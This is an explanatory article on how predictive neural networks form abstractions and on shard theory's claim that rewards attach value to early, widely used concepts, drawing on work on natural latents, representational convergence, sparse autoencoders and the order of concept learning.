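# How predictive models learn abstractions, and why some concepts are easy to attach values to

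## Prediction, reward and the claim that links them

A predictive model is a machine learning system that learns by predicting parts of its input that it has not yet seen, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video. During training, it can develop internal variables that represent things behind the input, such as a person, an object, or the topic of a conversation. Such a variable, which researchers call an abstraction or concept, summarizes many details and keeps what helps to predict other things.

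In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), proposed that these concepts also shape what a learner comes to care about. They suggested that a reward attaches value to whichever concepts the learner is already using when the reward arrives. Learners would then naturally come to care about concepts that form early and are used constantly, especially objects. Turner and Pope applied this idea first to humans and, by extension, to AI systems.

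### Learning by prediction

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random values. The network takes an input and produces an output, and a formula, the loss function, turns that output into one number, which is high when the output was poor. Calculus then yields the gradient, which records for each parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step the other way:

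θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. A training run repeats the step many thousands of times or more.

A predictive loss measures how far a prediction is from the actual data. Training on it is self-supervised learning, which doesn't require anyone to label the data because the data already include the correct value for each prediction.

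A language model gives every possible next word in a text a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that follows. For example, the text might be "Anna put the juice in the fridge. An hour later she opened the fridge and took out the", and the next word "juice". A model that has learned only what kinds of things come out of fridges might give "juice" a probability of 2 per cent, for a loss of −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. A model that keeps track of what Anna put there might give it 60 per cent, for a loss of about 0.5. Gradient descent favours parameter changes that move the model from the first loss towards the second.

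Video works in much the same way. A ball rolls across a floor, passes behind a sofa and comes out on the other side, and the model has to predict each frame from the ones before. A simple loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual brightness of each pixel. Copying the last frame gives a low loss over most of the picture, because the walls and sofa don't move. But the copy puts the moving ball in the wrong place, and it misses the ball's reappearance entirely, because the frame before shows no ball. To predict the reappearance, the model needs some internal record of the ball's position and speed that lasts while the ball is hidden.

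Pope thinks brains learn this way too. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, he described the brain as predicting the input from all its senses at once and over several timescales, from what the eyes will see in the next second to whether the body is about to fall ill. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) uses "world model" to mean the predictive machinery and the concepts that a learner acquires from this kind of training.

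At any moment, a network's activity is a long list of numbers at each layer. The pattern that encodes something is a representation, and a single component of the pattern, or a single direction through the space of possible patterns, is a feature. None of the numbers is labelled "ball" or "juice", so to find out whether a concept is there, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activity as its input. In the sofa example, they would record the activity, h, over many clips, label each clip by whether a ball was behind the sofa, and fit weights w and a constant b so that the sign of w·h + b gives the right label. If the probe also works on clips that weren't used to fit it, the activity contains the information in a form that a simple rule can extract. The probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information, and testing that usually requires intervening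 on the activity itself.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the learner, called the agent, acts, changes its surroundings, and occasionally receives a number called the reward. The learning algorithm then changes the agent so that the kinds of behaviour that preceded a high reward become more likely in similar situations. Credit assignment is the process that determines which parts of the agent change. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gives a human example. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward centre responds, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or to tell a joke.

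Reward provides much less information than predictive loss. A page of text supplies a correct answer at every word, whereas a game of chess may supply only a single number at the end. *Shard Theory: An Overview*, a 2022 forum essay, argues that any very capable learner will need a prediction signal alongside its rewards for this reason. The agent's actions also help determine its training data, so a baby who never reaches for a cup doesn't learn what reaching for it leads to.

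Pope told AXRP that in both people and language models, most of the cognition comes from prediction, and a small amount of reinforcement learning directs it. A person's reward circuits are active throughout life, whereas developers have mostly trained language models on prediction first and added rewards afterwards.

### Two senses of "value"

Reinforcement learning has its own technical use of the word "value". The value of a situation s is the total reward that an agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

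V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E denotes the expected (average) outcome, r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ is the reward for the step after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot moves along a row of rooms and gets a reward of 1 on entering the kitchen at the end, and γ is 0.9. The hall next to the kitchen has a value of 1, the bedroom beyond it 0.9, and the attic beyond that 0.81. One algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of such estimates and repeatedly updates each room's estimate from those of its neighbours until the estimates settle. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes the reward of a distant state as rippling back through the table. Animals seem to do something similar. Pope gives the example of a dog whose trainer makes a sound before every treat. After a while, the sound itself works as a reward.

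In the other, everyday sense, to value something is to care about it. A learned value in this sense is a lasting influence on decisions that steers the learner towards or away from what a concept stands for. Pope identifies two points where this influence can act. It can affect which plans come to mind. For example, people who think about getting someone's mother out of a burning building picture a fire crew carrying her out, and few picture an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. It can also affect which plan a person prefers when comparing two.

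Either sense can apply without the other. The robot's table contains only predictions of reward, and a person can care about a friend without predicting any reward. Turner suggests testing whether an agent cares about reward itself or about the thing that brings it by seeing whether it reliably picks the reward signal without the pizza over the pizza without the reward signal.

Theorists also place two demands on "reward" when they use reinforcement learning to model natural agents, which de Font Reaulx separates in slides from 2026. They want reward to provide update signals, which requires something simple enough to be innate, and they want it to be what the agent is trying to achieve. Turner keeps only the first demand in his essay. He argues that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it, and that whether the agent ends up wanting reward is a separate question.

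### The baby and the juice

Turner and Pope made their case on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss work on AI alignment. In July 2022, they and their colleagues began a series there called *Shard Theory*, which grew to twelve essays. The central essay, which Turner and Pope published that September, includes the story of a baby who comes to want juice.

Turner and Pope follow Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, in assuming that the cortex starts out with mostly random local wiring and so has to learn its concepts. They also assume that the cortex learns by prediction and that the genome supplies some crude reward circuits. In the story, one of these circuits responds when a hungry baby has sugar on her tongue.

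At first the baby has almost no world model. She happens to grab a pouch of apple juice and sip from it, the sugar circuit responds, and the reward strengthens whatever led to the sip. She develops a reflex that moves her arm towards a pouch when it is in the middle of her view, but this reflex doesn't help her get juice that is behind her.

Meanwhile, by learning to predict, she comes to represent the room as containing juice that she cannot see. One day she turns round and sees the pouch, which triggers the old reflex, and the reward follows. Credit assignment now strengthens turning round in situations where she believes the juice is behind her. Through many repetitions, her habits become tied to concepts in her world model. Simple planning comes next, and she already has most of what it requires because she has been learning all along to predict the effects of her own movements. From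 then on, the tendencies she developed through past juice rewards favor plans that she expects to end in juice. Turner and Pope call such a bundle of tendencies a shard, a learned value that is active only in certain contexts, here the ones that resemble past encounters with juice.

Turner and Pope explain why she would come to want juice, even though the reward came from a sugar detector, by what she was thinking at the time. The decisions that led to the sip used her concept of a juice pouch. She had no thought like "this will set off my sugar circuit", so the reward could not strengthen one. They add that an adult who loves juice would refuse a wire that stimulated the circuit directly, because she could foresee that she would have less juice if she spent her life using it.

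Turner and Pope called all this speculation and said they had left out the hedges for brevity. Others have since retold the story. The 2022 overview tells it with a baby and a lollipop, and *shard theory is it true for humans*, a 2024 forum post, discusses the juice version alongside the psychology of conditioning. Turner and Pope extend the idea beyond juice by conjecturing that the order in which a brain learns its abstractions leads people in general to care about certain objects in the real world.

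### The argument in four premises

The reasoning behind that conjecture is spread over several of the essays. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. **Predictive training yields abstractions, and different learners form much the same ones.** Two babies who grow up in different houses both end up with a concept of a cup. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a thought experiment about an agent that learns to value diamonds, relies on this step: Turner expects the agent to have a diamond concept to the extent that the "natural abstractions hypothesis" holds, a conjecture that many different learners settle on the same concepts.

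2. **Some abstractions are learned earlier than others, in a predictable order.** Turner and Pope sketched a timeline of how a baby's world model might grow out of prediction alone. They admitted that they had made up the details. The argument needs only that there is an order, and that it holds from one learner to the next.

3. **When reward arrives, the change falls mostly on concepts that the learner already represents and is using.** Turner thinks it easier to update a learner along the lines of its existing concepts. His example is someone who already runs from wolves: after one fright from a bear, that person can learn to run from large furry animals in general. At the limit, a learner cannot come to value a concept that it does not represent anywhere, as the overview points out. Short of that limit the premise is about availability, meaning how strongly and how simply a concept is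 represented at the moment of the update.

4. **A concept that carries value tends to keep it against concepts learned later.** Suppose that the baby grows up to be a chemist and learns about sucrose, which matches her sugar circuit better than "juice" ever did. Her juice habits already bring in the reward, so each new reward goes on crediting the concept that those habits use, and "sucrose" gets little chance to take over. Turner's phrase for this is "job security".

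The conclusion is that concepts learned early and used widely are easy to value, meaning that a learner comes to value them after only a few rewards, even if those rewards are not given very precisely.

The third premise could be true without the others, but it would then imply only that each learner comes to value something it has already grasped. The first two make it possible to predict, before any reward arrives, which concepts those will be. They also extend the prediction to learners in general, so evidence from infants could bear on video models and vice versa. The fourth matters for any learner that keeps learning. Without it, the baby might want juice at two but, as a chemist at thirty, want sucrose or the sugar circuit itself instead.

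## What an abstraction is, and whether different learners form the same ones

Testing the first premise requires a way to tell when two learners share an abstraction. The definition "an internal variable that summarizes many details" is too loose to provide one.

### Summaries that predict

Suppose X is everything a learner has observed about one part of the world, and Y is something elsewhere or later that it has to predict. A summary f(X) keeps everything relevant to Y if

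P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

This means that someone who knows only the summary can predict Y as well as someone who knows every detail of X. An abstraction is a summary that is much smaller than X but predicts many different Y almost as well as X does. In the sofa example, X is the video up to when the ball disappears, Y is the frames that follow, and the summary is the ball's position and speed. John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agency, describes abstraction as summarizing whatever information in a chunk of the world is relevant "far away".

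A compressed photo is also a small summary, but it is meant to restore X itself. It therefore has to keep the pattern of the carpet, which an abstraction can drop because the pattern doesn't affect where the ball goes.

Some abstractions, such as "cup", are categories, which sort things into classes. Others, such as the ball's speed, vary continuously. Some categories are poor abstractions. "Furniture bought on a Tuesday" is a clear class, but if you know that a chair belongs to it, you can infer almost nothing else about the chair.

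A feature is part of a network's encoding. A network can spread one abstraction over many features, and a single neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures, so good prediction doesn't by itself determine which abstractions a learner has. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from this problem, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. Yet people seem to agree remarkably well on concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, far too few to pick out a word's meaning from every conceivable one. Wentworth and Lorell infer that babies have done nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before they hear the word.

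Wentworth's explanation is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he discussed on AXRP in May 2022. It holds that most human concepts summarize the information about a part of the world that is relevant far away from it, and that a wide range of minds and machines converge on approximately the same concepts. This depends on being able to divide the world into chunks with small summaries. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few numbers such as temperature and pressure cover most of what matters on the other side of the room. Wentworth thinks something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

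### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell turned part of this idea into a theorem. They imagine two learners who make the same predictions about two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each learner explains the observations using hidden variables, or latents, and the two may use different ones. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the two parts provide no information about each other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
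- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to recover Λ: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. The tolerance ε is zero in the exact case and small otherwise. When the data come in many tiny pieces, such as single molecules, you can group them into larger parts and require only that each large part be enough. For example, you can work out the temperature of a gas that has settled down from any sizeable region of it. Once you know the temperature, knowing about the molecules in one region doesn't help you predict those in a distant one.

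The theorem states that any latent Λ that satisfies mediation determines any latent Λ′ that satisfies redundancy. This is because X₁ and X₂ each contain the value of Λ′, so they share it, and under mediation everything they share goes through Λ. Therefore, if the first learner's latent is natural and the second learner's satisfies mediation, the second latent determines the first. If both are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how they label the values.

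Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. The second learner might use X₁ or X₂ as its latent, since both satisfy mediation. A latent that is recoverable whichever mediating latent the second learner uses must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

This proof also shows that the theorem does not fully establish the first premise. A learner that merely stored X₁ would satisfy the theorem, because some calculation could extract Λ from what it stored. But the argument about values requires the learner to represent the concept simply enough for a reward to attach to it. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive reason to expect this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity will often tend to represent it. The theorem also assumes that the two learners agree in their predictions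 and in how they divide the world into parts.

### A coin, a parity and the weather

A coin has an unknown bias, or probability of heads, that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An observer flips it 1,000 times. X₁ is the first 500 flips and X₂ is the last 500. If the bias is 0.7, each half will usually contain 350 heads, give or take 10. Before the first flip, the observer would expect 250 heads in the second half, but after seeing 350 in the first half, they would expect about 350 in the second. But an observer who knows the bias learns nothing about the second half from the first, so mediation holds exactly.

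Redundancy holds only roughly. Either half of the flips typically gives an estimate within about 2 percentage points of the true bias. On average, one half provides about 3.9 bits of information about the bias, and all 1,000 flips provide about 4.4. This fits the wording in *calculating natural latents via resampling*, an Alignment Forum post, which requires any one part to give approximately the same information about the latent as all the parts together. The theorem's condition is stricter, and the exact bias can't meet it because no finite number of flips reveals every decimal place.

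Wentworth and Lorell therefore calculate the error for a cruder variable. In their example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. She then notes the median of another 1,000 flips. The two medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, and the chance of such a bias is about 6 per cent. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within twice that amount, or about 0.12 bits.

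If a coin is known to be fair, the parity of the number of heads in 1,000 flips (whether the total is even or odd) fails both conditions. Even after 999 flips, both parities are equally likely, so neither half of the run provides any information about the parity of the total. Mediation also fails, because the two halves are independent only until you learn the parity. Once you know the total is even, you can infer from an odd count in the first half that the count in the second half is also odd.

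Weather is a harder case because no variable qualifies as a natural latent. Suppose that it rains on half of all days, and that tomorrow's weather matches today's three times out of four. The two days' weather then shares about 0.19 bits of information, which a latent should account for. But all four combinations of rain and dry weather occur, so a variable that you could read without error from either day would have the same value in all four, and a constant can't account for the shared information. Using today's weather as the latent satisfies mediation, but knowing tomorrow's weather still leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell accept that natural latents don't always exist. Where parts of the world are only loosely correlated, as here, their theorem gives no reason to expect two learners to form the same summary.

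### How to compare two networks

Researchers test whether trained networks converge in practice by giving two networks the same inputs and comparing how each network relates the inputs to one another. They can't compare the networks' activity number by number, because the twelfth unit of one network need not correspond to the twelfth unit of the other.

One measure uses nearest neighbours. For each input i, the researcher finds the k other inputs whose activity is most similar in network A, does the same in network B, and calculates the share that appears in both lists:

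overlap(i) = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The score is the average over all inputs. Two unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1) by chance.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of inputs. Each network yields a table K of pairwise similarities, which the researcher centres so that overall averages drop out. The score is then the cosine of the angle between the two tables:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

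It equals 1 when the tables are identical except for scale. A related method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), correlates the two networks' pairwise distances, often after ranking them. These measures can disagree. If two networks both place a mug closest to a cup, but one puts them almost together and the other puts them far apart, their nearest neighbours match even though their distances differ.

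### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data and training objective. For their best-known evidence, they gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then compared which ten items each model represented as most similar to a given item. The stronger language models agreed more with the vision models.

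Agreement was modest. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for one vision model and one language model in *Back into Plato's Cave* and found an overlap of 0.135. On average, the two models shared 1.35 of every ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.

The upward trend may also have an artificial cause. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. The CKA expected by chance rises as the networks get wider relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck. Two 40-layer networks, for example, have 1,600 pairs of layers to compare.

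To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images, repeated the procedure, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced. The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

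Koepke and colleagues then questioned how close these neighbours are. In a collection of 1,024 images, the closest match to a picture may not be very close, and two models may both pick it because the collection has nothing closer. When they searched 15 million images instead, the overlap between the vision model and the language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. For a photo of a car, the vision model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same make.

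The agreement persisted when Koepke and colleagues raised the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of the collection. They infer that images and text lead to the same broad categories but different arrangements within them. Longer captions brought the two kinds of model closer, but only up to 100 to 250 words. More recent language models fell short of the trend that Huh and colleagues found, at least when Koepke and colleagues ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

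The debate has since shifted to what counts as agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the inputs in each network by the shortest possible tree of links. Stronger models had more of these links in common, which the paper took as evidence of convergence beyond local neighbourhoods. The trend flattened as the comparison required link lengths to match more closely.

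Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute several of these readings. In the model pairs they studied, about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree added little to the older measure. They also found that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove a trend in CKA. When they compared fixed layers, the trend kept its direction. They attribute at least part of the collapse in the larger collections to ten neighbours covering a shorter distance when there are more inputs. They consider it an open question whether the whole arrangement converges.

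The first premise does not depend on most of what is in dispute here. Two learners who can both tell cups from dogs have enough in common for the story of the baby and the juice to work, even if they order the cups differently. This coarse agreement remains in all of these re-measurements. The finer disagreements would matter for predicting exactly how far a learned value extends, such as whether a learner that values juice would also value a fruit-flavoured drink.

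A high score doesn't establish that two networks share a concept. Suppose that boats and water always appear together in a set of photos. One network might represent boats and the other water, and both would still group the photos in the same way. We would need photos of boats on trailers to tell the networks apart. A low score is just as hard to interpret, because two networks can encode the same information differently.

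### One world, seven tasks

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) gives an example of such hidden agreement and tests one explanation for convergence. Park trained small language models on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two cities are or whether two lines between cities cross. There were seven kinds of question, all about the same map. The training data identified the cities only by code names and never included their coordinates.

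Models that learned only one task arranged the cities very differently. For example, the distance task produced thread-like shapes, and the angle task produced a two-dimensional sheet. CKA varied substantially even between models that had learned the same task from different random starting values. Yet a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from most of the single-task models, so these models had learned much the same facts about the map despite their low CKA scores.

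Park found that models with no task in common formed more similar representations when each had learned two or three tasks. Average CKA between them rose to about 0.85 in the later layers he examined. The models all had the same architecture, so differences in width or depth can't account for the rise. The result supports an explanation for convergence suggested by Huh and colleagues, that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. Predicting ordinary text or video involves many tasks at once, which is a reason to expect more convergence from broad predictive training than from narrow training. Park's evidence comes only from small models in an artificial world.

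Park also found that a shared map doesn't guarantee that later training will use it. He took a model that had learned all seven tasks and added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Further training on angles allowed the model to use the new cities in the other tasks, but further training on distances did not. When he trained on two tasks at once, a probe fitted to the old cities located the new ones with nearly ten times as much error if one of the tasks was distance. This is a reason for caution about the third premise, that reward acts through concepts the learner already has, because some of Park's training bypassed a concept that the model already had.

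### Whether a network has a definite list of concepts

Similarity scores compare whole arrangements of inputs. To compare individual concepts, researchers first have to divide a network's activity into features, and a common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, it consists of an encoder, which turns the activity a into a longer list z that is mostly zeros, and a decoder D, which reconstructs a from z. A typical version minimizes

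‖a − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second, weighted by λ, favours lists with few active entries. Researchers hope each entry will correspond to one concept.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether this procedure finds the same features each time. They trained two autoencoders on the same network with the same data, changing only the random starting values. They then matched each feature in one with a feature in the other and counted a pair as shared if the two were similar enough. The autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, a much larger one. Many of the unmatched features still had a clear meaning, so each autoencoder had missed concepts that the other found.

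Earlier researchers had reported more than 90 per cent agreement between smaller autoencoders of a different design, and Paulo and Belrose also found that this design produced more agreement. The number of shared features therefore depends partly on the autoencoders used. Both autoencoders described the same network, so the mismatch isn't evidence that separately trained networks learn different concepts.

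Paulo and Belrose suggest that there are many useful ways to divide a network's activity into categories, which can be divided again into narrower ones. This makes it harder to talk about "the" concepts in a network. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs the activity can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if a network represents boats and water separately, an autoencoder trained on its activity for photos that all contain both could treat them as a single concept.

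## Why prediction training learns some concepts before others

The second premise is that learners acquire abstractions in a predictable order. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) give a reason to expect this in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They studied a network simple enough that they could calculate exactly how it learns, and found that it learns broad distinctions before narrow ones, with timing that follows from the data.

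### Four living things

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. It has two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and its prediction for an input x is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

Both layers are linear, so a single layer with weights W = W₂W₁ could make the same predictions. The extra layer only affects how the network learns.

A small data set based on theirs has four items and seven properties:

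| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits such a table Σ into a sum of modes:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a pattern across the items, v, to a pattern across the properties, u. Its singular value, s, measures how much of the table it accounts for. This table has four modes. One gives all four items the same weight, so it amounts to "living thing". Another is positive for the canary and salmon and negative for the oak and rose, so it separates animals from plants. A third separates the canary from the salmon, and the fourth separates the oak from the rose.

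You can find each mode's strength, s, by counting shared properties. Each item has three properties and shares two of them with its closest relative and one with each of the other two items. Adding these counts, with a minus sign wherever the mode puts two items on opposite sides, gives s². The sum is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 for "living thing", 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for animal against plant, and 3 − 2 = 1 for the distinction within each pair of relatives. The singular values are therefore √7, √3, 1 and 1, apart from a common factor that doesn't affect the comparison.

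### The learning curve

Suppose that the weights start out small and random. The network's own table of predictions then has nearly the same modes, but the strength of each, a, starts close to zero and has to grow to s. Each layer contributes about √a, and gradient descent changes each layer in proportion to the weights in the other. The result is

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where the learning rate determines the time constant τ. While a is tiny, it grows like money at compound interest, and a stronger mode has a higher interest rate. From a starting value a₀, it follows an S-shaped curve:

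a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The time a mode takes to climb from a small value ε to within ε of its final strength is approximately

t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

When ε is very small, the logarithm differs little between modes, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s. The network learns "living thing" first. The distinction between animals and plants takes √7/√3, or about 1.5, times as long, and the individual kinds take about 2.6 times as long. With a larger ε of 0.001, the ratios are 1.4 and 2.3. When a network with this ε has half learned "living thing", it has learned only 9 per cent of the distinction between animals and plants and 2 per cent of the distinction between a canary and a salmon.

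In a single layer, by contrast, each mode grows fastest at the start and slows down as it approaches s. The remaining gap shrinks at the same percentage rate whether the mode is strong or weak, so a mode comes within ε of s after a time of τ ln(s/ε). For ε = 0.001, that is between 6.9τ and 7.9τ for all four modes, so a single layer learns them all at about the same time.

### What the network believes along the way

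Learning in stages can make a guess worse before it gets better. When the network has learned only "living thing", it estimates the chance that a salmon can fly at 0.25, because one in four living things in the table flies. After it separates animals from plants, the estimate rises to 0.5. It drops to zero only when the network separates salmon from canaries. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who say that worms have bones, even though nobody has taught them that.

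They also worked out what happens when someone tells the network something new about a familiar item. They assumed that it changes only the weights from its hidden layer to the new property, and leaves its existing concepts alone. The network then extends the property from item i to item j in proportion to the similarity of their hidden activity, h:

ŷ = hᵢ·hⱼ / ‖hᵢ‖²

For a new fact about canaries, this gives:

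| What the network has learned so far | Salmon can fly | New canary fact, applied to salmon | New canary fact, applied to oaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living thing | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Also animal against plant | 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Also the individual kinds | 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

This model has no reward, but attaching a new property to fixed concepts resembles how Turner and Pope think reward attaches value. If the resemblance holds, what a reward teaches someone to value depends on which concepts they already have. A baby who got her first juice before she could tell drinks apart would start out liking drinks in general. According to the theory, learners pick up broad categories early, and "juice" is a fairly narrow one.

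### When the order changes

A category can also be too weak to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a group of Kₒ items that tend to share K_f properties, hidden among Nₒ items and N_f properties that are otherwise random. If the group's properties occur with probability p inside it and q elsewhere, its coherence is

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

The network doesn't learn the category unless C exceeds 1. Even a small category can meet this threshold. When the first factor equals 1, 40 items that tend to share 40 properties are enough in a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties. A category like "furniture bought on a Tuesday" doesn't meet it, however large the category is, because p and q are nearly equal for every property.

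Broad categories don't always come first, either. Older children and adults name things most readily at a middle level, saying "bird" sooner than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues could give a middle level the largest singular value by making the categories at that level so unlike one another that the similarities between them were negative. Giving each item in the table more properties of its own isn't enough. With nine each, the singular values would be √15, √11, 3 and 3, which are closer together but in the same order.

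The formula for a(t) depends on several assumptions. The inputs for different items must be uncorrelated, so a picture of a canary can't look more like a salmon than an oak. The learning rate must be small enough that the network sees many examples before its weights change much. The initial weights must also be small, which matters for the first premise too. When Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks from small weights, the two networks in each pair learned nearly the same similarities between items. When the initial weights were large, the two networks made the same predictions but learned different similarities.

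The formula treats learning as continuous, but real training moves in steps. A later proof in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019) analyses these steps without an exact formula. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proved that the network first settles on the patterns u and v, then learns their strengths. In suitably rescaled time, each mode switches on at 1/(2s), which matches the halfway point of the curve above. The predictions barely change between these moments.

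### From properties to words

A language model learns from text, not from a list of properties to predict. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) object that theories like Saxe's leave out how the data are distributed and so don't apply to self-supervised learning. They start from how often words occur near each other. In WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, "bird" sits below "animal" and "owl" below "bird". In their curve for organisms, the association between two words drops by about 70 per cent with each step between them in this hierarchy. Nava and Wyart proved that whenever association decreases with distance in an idealized tree, the strongest modes that divide the tree separate its largest branches, and weaker modes separate smaller ones.

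They found this pattern in word2vec, an early method that represents each word as a list of numbers, and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model. Their theory describes only the arrangement at the end of training. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) works out mathematically how a close approximation of word2vec changes during training. The approximation learns one independent group of directions at a time. If the strongest groups come first, as in Saxe's network, word2vec should separate animals from plants before it separates owls from other birds.

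Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) brought the argument closer to language models in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*. Their table has a row for every word and a column for every context, with a 1 wherever the word follows the context at least once in the training text. They then subtract each column's average, which removes whatever all words have in common, so no mode corresponds to "living thing". For sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the strongest mode separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals.

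Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that each mode appears at a time proportional to 1/σ, where σ is its singular value in this table. But their proof uses a squared error, while language models minimize a logarithmic loss. It also lets training adjust each context's representation freely, while in a real model all contexts share the same parameters. They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with the logarithmic loss. By the 20th pass through the data, it could distinguish contexts that called for an animal from those that called for a plant. It learned finer classes, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes. Larger language models would have to be measured separately.

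A mode needn't correspond to a concept people would recognize. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis examined modes from children's stories and Wikipedia text, most individual modes had no clear meaning. Recognizable groups, such as past-tense verbs and proper names, appeared when they combined five to seven modes and sorted words by whether they were on the positive or negative side of each. So the order in which a network learns modes only partly determines the order in which it learns concepts.

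### Stepwise learning from images

Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, found similar stages in vision networks. In the method they analysed, Barlow Twins, the network receives two random crops of the same photo and represents each as a list of d numbers. The loss, in a slightly simplified form, is

L = ‖C − I‖²

C is a table of correlations between one crop's numbers and the other's, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Minimizing L makes each number agree across the two crops and keeps different numbers uncorrelated.

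Simon and colleagues solved this for a single linear layer. Each mode has an eigenvalue γ, which measures how consistently a pattern in one crop recurs in the other. A mode with initial size s₀ stays small until about

t = −ln(s₀²γ) / (8γ)

and then grows rapidly. Patterns that survive cropping well come first, and each one lowers the loss by 1. Saxe's network needed two layers for this kind of compounding, but here one layer is enough because the weights enter C twice, once for each crop.

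They then trained ResNet-50, a deep image network, with Barlow Twins and two related methods, SimCLR and VICReg. With small initial weights, the loss fell in clear steps. With standard settings, the directions still divided into those that had grown and those that hadn't, although with two of the methods several directions seemed to grow at once. A fourth method, BYOL, didn't immediately show the steps.

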